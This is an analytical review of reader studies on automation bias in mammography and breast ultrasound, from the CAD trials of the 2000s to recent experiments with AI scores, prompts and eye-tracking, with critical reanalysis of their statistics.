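### A test set full of missed cancers

CAD had missed only about 16 of the trial's 60 cancers, too few to show reliably what readers do when the software fails. For their 2004 study, Alberdi and colleagues therefore assembled a new set of 60 cases, 30 of them cancers, from the manufacturer's archive. CAD had missed 20 of the cancers, prompting only the wrong places on 11 and placing no prompts on nine. The researchers made the set resemble the trial's in most other respects. Twenty readers from the trial read the new set with CAD, and nobody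 warned them that the program would do much worse this time.

Readers using CAD recalled 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% in the trial. The researchers had not planned a comparison without CAD because they only wanted to estimate how often readers fail when the software does. But such a low figure could mean either that CAD had misled the readers or that the cancers were exceptionally hard to detect, so the researchers asked 19 other readers to judge the same films without CAD. Those readers recalled 68% of the cancers.

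Both explanations turned out to be partly right. Six of the most experienced readers went back over the 30 cancers, this time knowing where each one was. From their comments the researchers concluded that six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. Leaving those out narrows the gap but does not close it:

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 cancers recalled | 52% | 68% |
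| 24 visible cancers recalled | 61% | 73% |
| Of these, 10 that CAD marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Of these, 9 with prompts only in the wrong places | 55% | 67% |
| Of these, 5 with no prompts | 33% | 54% |
| Healthy women not recalled | 90% | 86% |

The 21-point gap on unmarked cancers is based on only five cancers. Readers also could not be randomly assigned to the two groups, because the second group was not part of the original plan. Twelve of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it.

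The group with CAD also seemed less inclined to recall women in general. They recalled fewer healthy women and fewer of the correctly marked cancers, where CAD should have helped, though neither difference was statistically significant. If this reluctance accounts for 9 points of the 21-point gap, missing prompts account for about 12. This is a rough estimate, because a general reluctance to recall would probably lead readers to miss more faint cancers than obvious ones. So missing prompts probably had a smaller effect than the table suggests.

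Taplin and colleagues (2006) avoided the problem of unmatched groups by having the same 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without CAD. According to the handbook chapter *Computer Aided Detection*, by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, these radiologists too were less likely to judge a visible mass to be cancer when CAD had left it unmarked. That makes it hard to attribute the 2004 result entirely to the choice of readers.

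The mix of cases in the test set also limits the 2004 result. In each of the trial's three sets of 60, CAD had left one or two cancers unmarked, along with six to 11 healthy cases. In the new set, it left nine cancers and 18 healthy cases unmarked, so one in three unmarked cases was a cancer. Readers had learned from the trial that an unmarked case was usually normal, and they applied this to the new set, where it was much less true.

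Few of the 20 participants seem to have noticed that CAD was missing a larger proportion of cancers than before. Only ten returned a questionnaire afterwards, but four of those thought the proportion was the same. Five found the prompts more useful than in the trial because fewer were distracting.

The experiment shows what can happen when readers keep trusting software in a setting where it performs worse than they are used to. It can't be used to estimate how many cancers a clinic would miss, because cancers the software leaves unmarked are much rarer in real screening.

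### The best readers and the hardest cancers

The group returned to the original trial to ask whom CAD had helped and whom it had hindered. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, gave each cancer and each reader a score, using only the sessions without CAD. A cancer's *difficulty* (d) is the share of readers who missed it. A reader's *discriminating ability* (s) is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a reader who recalls women at random scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Someone with a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 82% scores 0.57, which was the average in the trial. The *impact* of CAD is then a difference between two probabilities:

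impact(d, s) = P(recall with CAD) − P(recall without CAD)

Both probabilities are for a reader of ability s looking at a cancer of difficulty d. The researchers estimated each with logistic regression, a standard way of fitting probabilities to yes-or-no outcomes, and plotted the difference as a map. CAD helped for combinations of reader and cancer where the difference is positive, and did harm where it is negative.

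Based on the map, the cancers were divided at a difficulty of 0.5 and the readers at an ability of 0.65. For the 44 less discriminating readers, CAD raised sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). For the six most discriminating readers, it lowered sensitivity on the 15 difficult cancers by 14.5 points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7). That is about 32 more correct recalls in 1,977 decisions for the larger group and about 13 fewer in 89 decisions for the smaller one. CAD had correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only four of the 15 difficult ones.

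This result is uncertain. The researchers chose both cut-offs after seeing where on the map help seemed to turn into harm. This exaggerates the contrast, and the confidence intervals are not adjusted for it. Taylor and colleagues had looked for a difference between more and less able readers in the same data and reported no evidence of one.

Luck may also explain part of the result. The six best readers from any one session will include some who did unusually well by chance, and they will tend to do worse in another session whatever software they use, an effect called regression to the mean. Povyakalo and colleagues doubted that this mattered much because discriminating ability was not significantly related to sensitivity, but a p-value of 0.08 does little to rule out a relationship.

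The pattern across cancers is more persuasive, because regression to the mean should have produced the opposite. Cancers that seem hard in one session, partly through bad luck, should seem a little easier in the next, and easy ones a little harder. With CAD, the hard cancers became harder and the easy ones easier. The six readers also recalled only about 26% of the difficult cancers with CAD, down from 40% without it and slightly below the 29% that the other 44 readers recalled without CAD. Chance alone should have moved their rate towards that of the other readers, but not below it, though the difference is only about three recalls in 89 decisions.

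An exploratory analysis like this can show that an average effect near zero is compatible with real harm to some readers, and it can help identify what to study next. Establishing that the best readers should switch the software off would require fixing the cut-offs in advance and finding the same pattern in new readers.

### What readers had actually marked

All of these results count recalls, but a reader can correctly recall a patient for the wrong reason. During the trial, readers had drawn the areas that worried them on paper forms. For *CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008), a member of the research team traced those marks by hand and compared them with the CAD prompts and with one expert radiologist's record of where the cancers were. The team excluded 14 obvious cancers because every reader had recalled them in both sessions, and analysed the other 45.

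In about 13.5% of the recalls of women with these cancers, the reader had not identified the cancer as suspicious and recalled the woman because of something else. The cancer may still be diagnosed, but further tests could concentrate on the wrong part of the breast. CAD seems not to have caused these recalls, since there were 196 with it and 196 without. The equal totals are a coincidence, as only 78 involved the same reader and the same cancer both times. These recalls also make the total recall count only a rough measure of how often readers identified the cancers.

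The two opposing effects appeared again at the level of individual areas. When CAD had correctly marked part of a cancer, readers were 2.0 percentage points more likely to call it suspicious than without CAD, and when CAD had not marked it, they were 3.7 points less likely to do so. False prompts had the largest effect, making readers 4.9 points more likely to call a harmless area suspicious.

Alberdi and colleagues repeated the analysis by reader skill, this time scoring readers and cancers over both sessions to guard against regression to the mean. The best 10 to 20% of readers still appeared to do worse with CAD on moderately difficult areas, even though CAD had marked those areas correctly. Readers may trust a correct prompt less when it is surrounded by obviously false ones. This finding gives some support to the 2013 result, but it is not independent confirmation because it comes from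 the same 50 readers.

### Not seeing, and seeing but dismissing

A missing prompt could lead to an omission error in two ways. In *reduced search*, the reader sees no prompts, looks less carefully and never notices the lesion. In *reinterpretation*, the reader notices something ambiguous but decides it is harmless because CAD has not marked it. The reader is then using a detection aid to help with diagnosis.

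Having readers search the films before they see any prompts should protect against reduced search, but not against reinterpretation, which happens afterwards. The trial's readers and the 20 readers in the 2004 experiment were all told to look at the films first. If they did, that is a reason to suspect reinterpretation.

Alberdi and colleagues add a subtler possibility in their handbook chapter. A reader who knows that prompts are coming may provisionally dismiss a borderline finding, expecting CAD to mark it if it matters. The reader breaks no rule, because they never change a decision over a missing prompt, but the outcome still depends on whether CAD marks the finding.

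The readers' forms don't show whether a reader didn't notice a lesion or saw it and dismissed it, because the trial asked readers to mark only what looked suspicious or needed further investigation. Other researchers tried to find out by observing readers and questioning them.

Hartswood, Procter and Williams (1998), in *Prompting in practice*, observed five radiologists at a Scottish centre using PROMAM, an experimental prompting system. The radiologists had been trained to treat prompts only as cues to look and to judge each area from the film alone. But after 11 of 16 sessions with prompts, they reported that the prompts had affected at least one recall decision. Several had found the absence of a prompt reassuring, though one added, "It might just be falsely reassuring sometimes."

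The film readers had also learned to save effort. They guessed in advance what PROMAM would mark, and one put her success rate at about half. Some dismissed prompts based on their shape or position on the printout, looking back at the film only briefly. One radiologist worried that a real lesion might one day appear at a spot near the film's edge where the system was always "crying wolf".

Alberdi and colleagues observed readers for about a month, in the trial and in ordinary screening work, and reported similar behaviour with ImageChecker in their 2005 paper. One reader, looking at dense breasts, said she would probably have let the case go without the prompt but would now probably recall it. Others cited the absence of a prompt as evidence against recall. The team found no evidence in either the trial or the 2004 experiment that readers searched less, and thought reinterpretation was the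 better supported explanation.

That comparison is somewhat biased against reduced search. The observers had asked readers to think aloud, and readers can talk about a shadow they saw and dismissed but not about one they never saw, so this method was more likely to find reinterpretation than reduced search.

Reinterpretation also isn't obviously a fault, since the absence of a mark is some evidence against cancer. ImageChecker's label nevertheless warned users against dropping a finding because the device hadn't marked it. Alberdi and colleagues suspected that such a rule was psychologically impossible to follow, and suggested teaching readers roughly how much weight the absence of a mark deserves.

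Testing directly whether readers search less requires recording where they look. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a later eye-tracking experiment with current AI, in which readers showed signs of searching less when the software missed a cancer.

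## Experiments in which current AI gives wrong advice on mammograms

Current AI gives scores and categories as well as prompts, so readers have more advice to follow, right or wrong, than they had with CAD. In the best-known experiment on this, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues used no working AI. They gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system and deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

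The radiologists assigned a BI-RADS category to each of 50 mammograms with a suggested category in view. For the first ten, which served to build trust, every suggestion was correct. Of the next 40, 12 came with a wrong one. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives the readers' average experience of mammography, shown here with their results:

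| Group | Readers | Experience | Correct when suggestion was right | Correct when suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 10.8 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

"Correct" means choosing exactly the right category. Rating a 2 as a 3 counts as an error, and so does rating a 5 as a 2, so these percentages don't measure the rates of missed cancers or needless recalls.

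They also don't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because the radiologists never rated the mammograms unaided. The gap of 60 percentage points among the inexperienced readers is between their accuracy with correct suggestions and with wrong ones, and the correct suggestions presumably helped. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten Romanian residents with three to 12 months' experience of breast imaging chose the same category as two experts in 46.6% of readings without AI, which gives a very rough idea of what novices can do alone. If the inexperienced readers in the 2023 experiment were about as good, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by about 33 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 27. The two groups rated different images, though, so the true split could be quite different.

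Deferring to the program also made sense for most of these readers. The program was right for 28 of the last 40 mammograms (70%). If the percentages in the table apply to those 40, the inexperienced readers got about 62% right and the very experienced about 71%. Someone who copied every suggestion would have done better than the inexperienced readers and almost as well as the very experienced ones. The inexperienced readers may have sensed this. Their median rating was nine out of ten for the program's accuracy and two out of ten for their own skill.

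*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, credits the experiment with strong internal validity because it compared each reader with themselves. That seems a little generous, because the mammograms with wrong suggestions were different from those with right ones and may have been harder to rate. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues misquote the result as showing that readers wrongly followed the AI in 20 to 45% of cases. Those figures are roughly the shares of wrongly advised cases that readers got right.

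### A pull towards the software's threshold

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used the actual output of a real program, Insight MMG, including its errors. They selected 758 screening examinations from 2010 to 2013, half of them from women whose cancer was found within two years. Three radiologists assessed the examinations through double reading and consensus discussion, first without AI and then six weeks later with its scores and prompts. Nobody told them how many of the women had cancer.

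| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

The first three rows give results after the consensus discussion. The last row counts the AI's flags, which no one discussed.

With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had found without it, and found 16 that they had missed without it. They also recalled 71 fewer healthy women. Across women with and without cancer, their correct decisions rose from 562 to 610, so it would be one-sided to describe the experiment only as AI causing missed cancers.

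After seeing the AI output, the two readers withdrew a total of 168 flags and added six. Of the withdrawn flags, 57 were on women with cancer. Almost all were on examinations the reader had first rated 3 on the five-point scale, and readers rarely withdrew flags on examinations they had rated 4 or 5.

The published counts also imply that AI affected the consensus discussion as well as the individual readers. Of the 16 cancers detected only with AI, readers newly flagged five. A reader had flagged the other 11 without AI, but the discussion had dismissed them. Of the 39 cancers missed only with AI, 28 were no longer flagged by either reader. The other 11 were still flagged, but the discussion dismissed them.

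Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish two effects that are both called automation bias. In one, wrong advice leads to more mistakes of every kind. In the other, readers drift towards the software's operating point, making one kind of mistake more often and the other less often. Their results look like drift, since the radiologists' sensitivity moved half of the way from its unaided level to the AI's, and their specificity moved two-thirds of the way. Such drift could be useful if a service wanted its readers to behave more alike and chose the threshold well.

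The paper's counts don't support its claim that readers wrongly withdrew flags more often when the signs of cancer were subtle, such as architectural distortion (tissue pulled out of its normal pattern), than when they were striking, such as microcalcifications. Readers did withdraw flags on subtle signs more often, but they were usually right to. The first reader withdrew 29 out of 100 flags for distortion and 8 out of 100 for calcifications. Of the 29 women with distortion, 23 turned out to be healthy, compared with three of the eight with calcifications. The first reader therefore wrongly withdrew six flags per 100 for distortion and five per 100 for calcifications. The second reader wrongly withdrew four of 102 for distortion and seven of 115 for calcifications.

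### What a list full of cancers does to readers

Even without AI, the study radiologists found 81% of the cancers and recalled 33% of the healthy women, while the readers who had judged the same images in ordinary screening found 61% and recalled 2%. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the study radiologists gradually realised how many of the women had cancer and unintentionally began to flag more readily.

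Even rational readers can show this *prevalence effect*. Suppose a faint asymmetry is five times as common in women with cancer as in healthy women. In a screening list where 0.6% of women have cancer, a woman with this finding has about a 3% chance of cancer. In a list where half the women have cancer, her chance is 83%. A sensible reader would therefore treat the same image differently in the two settings.

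The study readings differed from the original ones in more than prevalence. Different radiologists read the images, they had no earlier mammograms or biopsy history, and they knew that no woman would suffer from a needless recall. The shifts of 20 and 31 points combine the effects of prevalence and these other differences.

The prevalence effect also changes how to interpret the AI result. The researchers had set the program's threshold for ordinary screening, while the radiologists had adapted to a list where half the women had cancer. The AI output moved them back towards a standard that didn't suit that list, and this mismatch probably caused some of the 39 lost cancers. In a real screening service, an average reader and a program with this threshold would start with about the same specificity, so the program would have less scope to shift the reader's threshold.

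Software can create lists with unusually high or low cancer prevalence by sorting women into high-risk and low-risk groups before anyone reads the images. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues expect readers of the high-risk list to flag more examinations and readers of the low-risk list to flag fewer. The size of the effect would depend on how sharply the software separates the two groups. Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, quotes the Harvard vision scientist Jeremy Wolfe as saying that removing half the examinations from a North American screening list would only raise prevalence from about 0.4% to 0.8%. Wolfe also notes that people miss more targets when targets are rare, which suggests that readers of the low-risk list would be the most likely to miss a cancer when one is present.

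### Missed cancers and reassuring prompts

Al-Bazzaz's program produced far more misses than false flags, so we can learn little from the experiment about how readers treat each kind of error. In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues chose cases so that the program made equal numbers of both. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with software from Lunit, the company that makes Insight MMG. The program showed a prompt wherever its score reached 10 out of 100. It missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked healthy tissue in another 14. In the remaining 32, it correctly marked 26 cancers and left six healthy women's mammograms unmarked.

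| Cases | Measure (median reader) | Unaided | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 cancers that the AI missed | Sensitivity | 71% | 39% |
| 14 healthy women with false prompts | Specificity | 21% | 39% |

Of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found about ten without AI and five or six with it.

The second result is much stranger, because prompts on healthy tissue should cause false alarms, and these seem to have prevented some. For specificity to rise from 21%, something about the AI output must have led readers to drop suspicions they had held six weeks earlier. The simplest explanation, that experienced readers recognise a bad prompt and ignore it, doesn't account for the rise, because ignoring the prompts would have left specificity unchanged.

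AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman whose images the AI marked with three prompts, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had marked something for recall without AI, and only two did with it. The scores may have caused the drop, since a reader who is already worried about an area may well take 35 out of 100 as good news. Taib's experiment counts this woman as a false positive because it showed prompts scored 10 or higher, but she would have counted as a correct negative in Al-Bazzaz's set-up, where the threshold for flagging an examination was 40.

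The Romanian residents provide a way to test this, because their software sorted its findings into low, medium and high suspicion. Cîrlig and colleagues had them rate 223 breasts, then rate them again four weeks later with the AI output and their own first answers in view. They changed their BI-RADS category in 216 of 2,230 readings, or 9.7%:

| AI output | Readings | Category lowered | Category raised |
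|---|---|---|---|
| No findings | 1,460 | 67 | 12 |
| Low suspicion | 70 | 5 | 1 |
| Medium suspicion | 370 | 16 | 49 |
| High suspicion | 330 | 3 | 63 |

(The split in the low-suspicion row is calculated from the totals.) When the software marked something as mildly suspicious, residents lowered their ratings more often than they raised them, just as they did when it found nothing. Six changes are far too few to prove anything, but their direction fits the explanation. Jessie Gommers, who led an eye-tracking study at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands, takes a similar view of low scores for whole examinations. In the Radiological Society of North America's release *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), she says a low AI score "likely reassured radiologists".

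Taib's result has two other possible explanations. When the software falsely marked one area, it left others unmarked, which may have reassured readers whose suspicion lay in an unmarked area. Or readers may have become less willing to recall anyone in the second round, whatever the software showed, which would explain both rows of the table. Breaking down the false prompts by score could distinguish these explanations from the idea that low scores reassure readers. If low scores do reassure them, specificity should rise where the scores were low and stay flat or fall where they were high.

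Whether low scores reassure readers affects how a manufacturer should set the software. AuntMinnie quotes the researchers' advice that vendors concentrate on avoiding missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false prompts, but without adding prompts, which slow readers down. Median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no prompts to 34 seconds with four or more. If low scores do reassure readers, lowering the display threshold might not help. A faint cancer that then got a prompt with a score of 15 would count as detected by the software, but the reader might be just as ready to dismiss it.

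### Looking less, and looking in the right place

Eye-tracking can show whether readers who miss an unmarked cancer have searched less carefully, which the CAD researchers could only guess at. Taib and colleagues recorded the readers' *fixations*, moments when the gaze rests on one spot. For cancers that the AI missed, the rate fell from 0.47 fixations a second to 0.44. For healthy women with false prompts, fixations shortened slightly, from 0.56 seconds to 0.54. According to Hall, correct AI output did not change the readers' fixations. This is some evidence against the idea that the readers had merely become quicker or more careless by the second round, since that should have affected all the cases.

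These recordings suggest that readers searched only slightly less. Their fixation rate fell by less than one fixation per 25-second reading, while sensitivity fell by almost half. In AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the radiologist Filippo Pesapane attributes the missed cancers to reduced search. It seems more likely that many readers looked at the cancer and dismissed it, or that in a few readings they stopped searching early, which the average doesn't show.

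An experiment by Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) gives another reason to doubt that less searching means worse reading. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 screening radiologists read 150 examinations, half of them from women with cancer, with and without the AI program Transpara. With AI, the radiologists' fixations covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, but they spent longer on the area of the actual lesion, 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4. Reading time barely changed.

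These radiologists did better with AI. Their *area under the curve* (AUC) rose from 0.93 to 0.97. AUC is the chance that a reader gives a randomly chosen woman with cancer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen healthy woman, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, though neither change was statistically significant.

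The two experiments used very different cases, which can explain why their results seem to disagree. Taib's team picked 28 of its 60 cases because the AI was wrong about them. In Gommers's set, the AI outperformed the radiologists who were using it, as Wolfe observes in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. Spending less time on unmarked tissue helps readers if the marks are in the right places but hurts them otherwise. An average over 150 mostly well-marked examinations can easily include a few cancers that readers missed because the AI did.

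Wolfe concludes that the readers "could have had more faith in this AI in this situation", a point rarely made in discussions of automation bias. They overruled correct advice often enough to do worse than the program alone. Readers can thus search less because of the software and still underuse its advice.

The layout of the software may have mattered too. Transpara showed its category for the whole examination immediately but showed its marks only after a click. Hall quotes the researchers' suggestion that radiologists searched as usual first and looked at the marked areas only after clicking. This could explain why they didn't reach the lesion any sooner with AI (3.8 seconds) than without it (3.4 seconds).

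### Silence and false alarms

Of these experiments, Taib's compares omission and commission errors most fairly, because it had 14 opportunities for each. Readers' sensitivity fell by 32 percentage points when the AI missed cancers, while its false prompts did not worsen their performance. Al-Bazzaz's counts of 168 withdrawn flags and six added ones exaggerate the difference between the two kinds of error. The AI failed to flag 118 of the women with cancer and wrongly flagged only 15 of the healthy women, so readers had about eight times as many chances to make an omission error.

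A false alarm also gives the reader a specific place to check, whereas after a missed cancer the reader has to search the whole breast. In the French experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, when the first reader (a radiologist or the AI) had wrongly drawn a box on a healthy breast, the second readers corrected the error in 193 of 394 readings (49%). When the first reader had missed a cancer, they caught it in 20 of 52 (38%).

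The French radiologists were also more likely to correct a wrong first opinion if it came from the AI than if it came from a colleague, with odds about twice as high. The AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot, so this isn't necessarily evidence against automation bias. Many of its false alarms were benign calcifications, and readers rejected 63% of the false boxes around large calcifications but only 21% of those around benign masses.

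Knowing who or what made the first reading also seems to have affected second readers' decisions. Sossavi and colleagues decided at random whether to tell the second reader. Readers who knew corrected an error in 19.1% of cases, compared with 13.6% for those who didn't. But their scepticism also led them to dismiss 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked.

False prompts can do harm. In the CAD trial, readers were more likely to call a harmless area suspicious if the software had marked it. CAD prompts carried no score, so readers had less help telling weak prompts from strong ones. The Romanian residents raised their category 112 times after a medium or high suspicion score. Of all their changes, up or down, 37% took them further from the experts' answer. Any real program will sometimes give healthy tissue a high score, and Taib's low-scoring example is a poor guide to how readers respond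 to such errors.

Further tests will usually correct a commission error. If a second reader doesn't catch an omission error, it may go unnoticed until the woman has symptoms or returns for her next screening.

### What experience protects against

In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Thomas Dratsch called it surprising that wrong suggestions affected even highly experienced radiologists. Still, when the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced readers chose the correct category more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. The very experienced group had only five people, and the middle group had only 13 months of mammography experience, so the experiment mostly compares five specialists with 22 relative beginners.

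Experience protected readers most clearly against suggestions that were too high. Dratsch and colleagues scored how much these wrong suggestions biased readers' ratings, and the average was 4.0 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for the middle group and 1.2 for very experienced readers. A small experiment on brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found a similar pattern. Nine readers looked at scans on which AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers called 63% of these scans unremarkable without the mark, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable either way.

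Experience seems to help much less when the AI fails to mark a cancer. Taib's readers had a median of 14 years' experience and still missed almost half of the cancers they had been finding. When the AI marks a benign calcification, a specialist can compare it with the thousands they have seen. When it leaves a doubtful shadow unmarked, the specialist has only the shadow to go on, and long experience with a good program can make them more likely to trust the lack of a mark. In an editorial that Hall quotes, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna warns that experienced radiologists who are used to a program performing well may overlook a change after a software update.

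Al-Bazzaz's experiment adds little here. With AI, the second reader withdrew 41% of positive readings, about twice the share for the two radiologists who shared the first-reader position. The paper describes the second reader as more experienced in one place, but elsewhere reports that this reader had over five years in breast imaging and the others had over ten.

Readers' confidence may matter more than their years of experience. The Romanian residents changed their category in 27% of readings where their initial confidence was two out of five, and in 3.6% where it was five. Advice is most useful in doubtful cases, but bad advice also does the most damage there. AI also made the residents more confident. They raised their confidence in 372 readings and lowered it in 57, while exact agreement with the experts rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%. When they changed their confidence but not their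 category, they usually said this was because they trusted the AI.

Less experienced readers also have more to gain when the AI is right. Goh, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, tested 17 readers in Singapore on 500 mammograms, half with cancer. With AI, sensitivity rose by 4.7 points among junior residents and 8.7 among senior residents, without any loss of specificity. The four consultants gained 2.0 points, which could be chance. Residents' readiness to follow the AI helped them in Singapore but hurt them in Dratsch's experiment, mainly because the AI was wrong more often there.

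### From the test set to the clinic

All of these researchers used sets with far more cancers than are found in screening, and some also included many AI errors. In Taib's experiment, the software missed 35% of the cancers and marked 70% of the healthy women. In Dratsch's, the AI's suggestions were wrong for 30% of the mammograms after the first ten. Pesapane's 2026 experiment had the same error rate and only six readers, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. In the 2004 CAD experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, the software had missed 20 of 30 cancers.

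Estimating the harm in a clinic from such results requires multiplying the harm per error by how often the error occurs. In the 2023 comparison by Sharma and colleagues, the AI failed to flag about 12% of the cancers that screening had found. If this led readers to miss about 45% of those unflagged cancers, the same proportion as for Taib's median reader, they would miss about five of every 100 cancers they now find. Cancers that readers noticed only because the AI prompted them would offset some or all of that loss, and a second reader might catch some of the missed cancers.

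That estimate could be too high or too low. Taib's readers had little experience using AI, and in a set with so many errors some may have grown wary of it. A radiologist who has used a reliable program for years might trust it more, so each of its rarer mistakes could do more harm. The low prevalence in real screening would also increase the harm from each mistake if Wolfe is right that people miss more when there is less to find. Readers meet wrong advice more often in enriched sets than in real screening, but it doesn't necessarily affect them more each time.

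In the experiments by Al-Bazzaz, Taib, Goh and Cîrlig, every reader worked first without AI and then with it, so the AI's effect can't be separated from that of other changes between the readings, such as practice, boredom or a better sense of how many cancers the set contained. This matters most for Goh's result, because residents who have just read 500 mammograms might improve anyway. It matters less for Taib's, because practice or memory should have helped readers find the unmarked cancers the second time. In Cîrlig's experiment, residents might have revised some answers just because they looked again, and seeing their first answers probably discouraged other changes.

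Researchers could deal with most of this by having half the readers start with AI. Sossavi and colleagues instead avoided the problem by showing each second reader each case once and choosing at random whether the first opinion came from the AI or a person. But they compared the AI's opinion with a colleague's, so their study can't show what the same radiologists would have decided without seeing another opinion.

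## Reader studies in breast ultrasound

In breast ultrasound, the reader and the software usually assess a lesion that someone has already found, and they disagree about how suspicious it is. Because the software grades every lesion it receives, the missing prompts that misled readers in the mammography experiments are rare here. Omission errors in ultrasound usually follow an explicit software rating of "benign" or "probably benign".

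The disagreements that matter most are between BI-RADS 3 (follow-up) and 4A (biopsy). Radiologists tend to err towards biopsy. Between 60% and 80% of American breast biopsies find benign tissue, according to AuntMinnie's *AI ultrasound tool could reduce unnecessary biopsies*.

Labels can make a radiologist and an AI program seem to disagree more than they do. S-Detect, a Samsung program built into ultrasound machines, has only two outputs, "possibly benign" and "possibly malignant". A radiologist who assigns 4A also thinks the lesion is probably benign, with a 2% to 10% chance of cancer, so an output of "possibly benign" doesn't contradict that rating. The output doesn't show whether the risk is above or below 2%, which is the distinction that matters.

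### The operator's share in the AI's opinion

The software analyses only the image and region a person gives it. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Performance of Breast Ultrasound in Opportunistic Screening Women*, tested S-Detect on 757 women at nine Chinese hospitals. The radiologist doing the scan saved the slice on which the lesion looked largest and clicked on the lesion's centre, and the program then classified it.

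Small differences in how people outline a lesion seem to have little effect on a program's output. Barinov and colleagues randomly shifted the corners of the radiologist's box by up to 20%, 20 times for each lesion. The program's output changed from "probably benign" to "suspicious" in 2.7% of cases and the other way in 3.3%. In *A Machine Learning Ensemble Based on Radiomics to Predict BI-RADS Category*, Interlenghi, Salvatore and colleagues (2022) had radiologists redraw 50 outlines by hand for a different program. That program assigned a different category to two lesions when the same radiologist redrew them eight weeks later, and to four when a colleague did.

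Both tests varied the outline on an image that someone had already chosen, but the choice of image may matter more. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, S-Detect's AUC ranged from 0.75 in central China to 0.89 in Beijing, on the same model of machine. Different patients or different habits in picking the slice could explain some of that range. A poorly chosen image also misleads a radiologist who reads only the saved images, so agreement with the software is then weaker evidence of a correct diagnosis than it seems.

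### Does a formed opinion resist the software?

Barinov and colleagues ran the best-known ultrasound experiment on how readers respond to AI. Three breast radiologists, with more than 20, 10 and 5 years' experience, rated 500 lesions from ACRIN 6666, an earlier ultrasound trial. In the first session they read sequentially, rating each lesion without AI and then again with the AI output. Four weeks later they read 450 of the lesions concurrently, with the AI output visible from the start, and the other 50 again without AI. The AI alone had an AUC of 0.865.

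| Radiologist | AUC unaided | AUC with AI, sequential | AUC with AI, concurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.821 |
| 2 | 0.754 | 0.767 | 0.831 |
| 3 | 0.733 | 0.786 | 0.799 |

All three radiologists improved significantly with concurrent reading, but none did with sequential reading. On average, they closed a little over a quarter of their gap with the AI with sequential reading and nearly three-fifths with concurrent reading. None matched the AI's standalone performance in either set-up.

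Barinov and colleagues attribute the difference to confirmation bias. They argue that a radiologist who sees the output at the outset treats it as one more piece of evidence, whereas one who has already reached a diagnosis may meet a dissenting recommendation with "intransigence". This is anchoring on one's own opinion. They also suggest why earlier studies of detection software found little effect of reading order. A reader using a detection aid adds the software's marks to his or her own finds, so the combined list is much the same whichever came first. When a diagnostic aid disagrees with the reader about a lesion, the reader has to either change the diagnosis or reject the software's.

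The argument is plausible, but the experiment is a weak test of it. All three radiologists read sequentially first and concurrently second, so by the second session they had seen the AI's assessment of every lesion and had time to decide how much to trust it. The 50 lesions without AI might have shown whether the radiologists had improved between sessions, but the researchers used them only to measure consistency. The significance tests compare sequential and concurrent reading with unaided reading, but not with each other, and for the third radiologist the two differ by only 0.013. Koios Medical, which makes the software, is listed among the authors' affiliations.

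A second experiment suggests that stubbornness is only part of the explanation. Yee's *CADx for breast ultrasound comparable to radiologists* attributes it to Wendie Berg's group at the University of Pittsburgh, which published the results as *Impact of Original and Artificially Improved Artificial Intelligence-based Computer-aided Diagnosis* (2021). In sequential readings, nine radiologists rated 319 lesions, 88 of them cancers, before and after seeing the software's output. The original program had an AUC of 0.77, worse than the radiologists' 0.82, and seeing its output did not significantly change their performance.

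The researchers then altered the output to make the program look better than it was. With artificially high sensitivity, the radiologists' average AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.88, and with artificially high specificity it rose from 0.82 to 0.89. Every radiologist improved in both conditions. So people who have committed to an opinion will change it, at least if the advice is good enough. But Barinov's radiologists gained only 0.03 on average from sequential reading, even though their program was much better than they were, so order may still have some effect.

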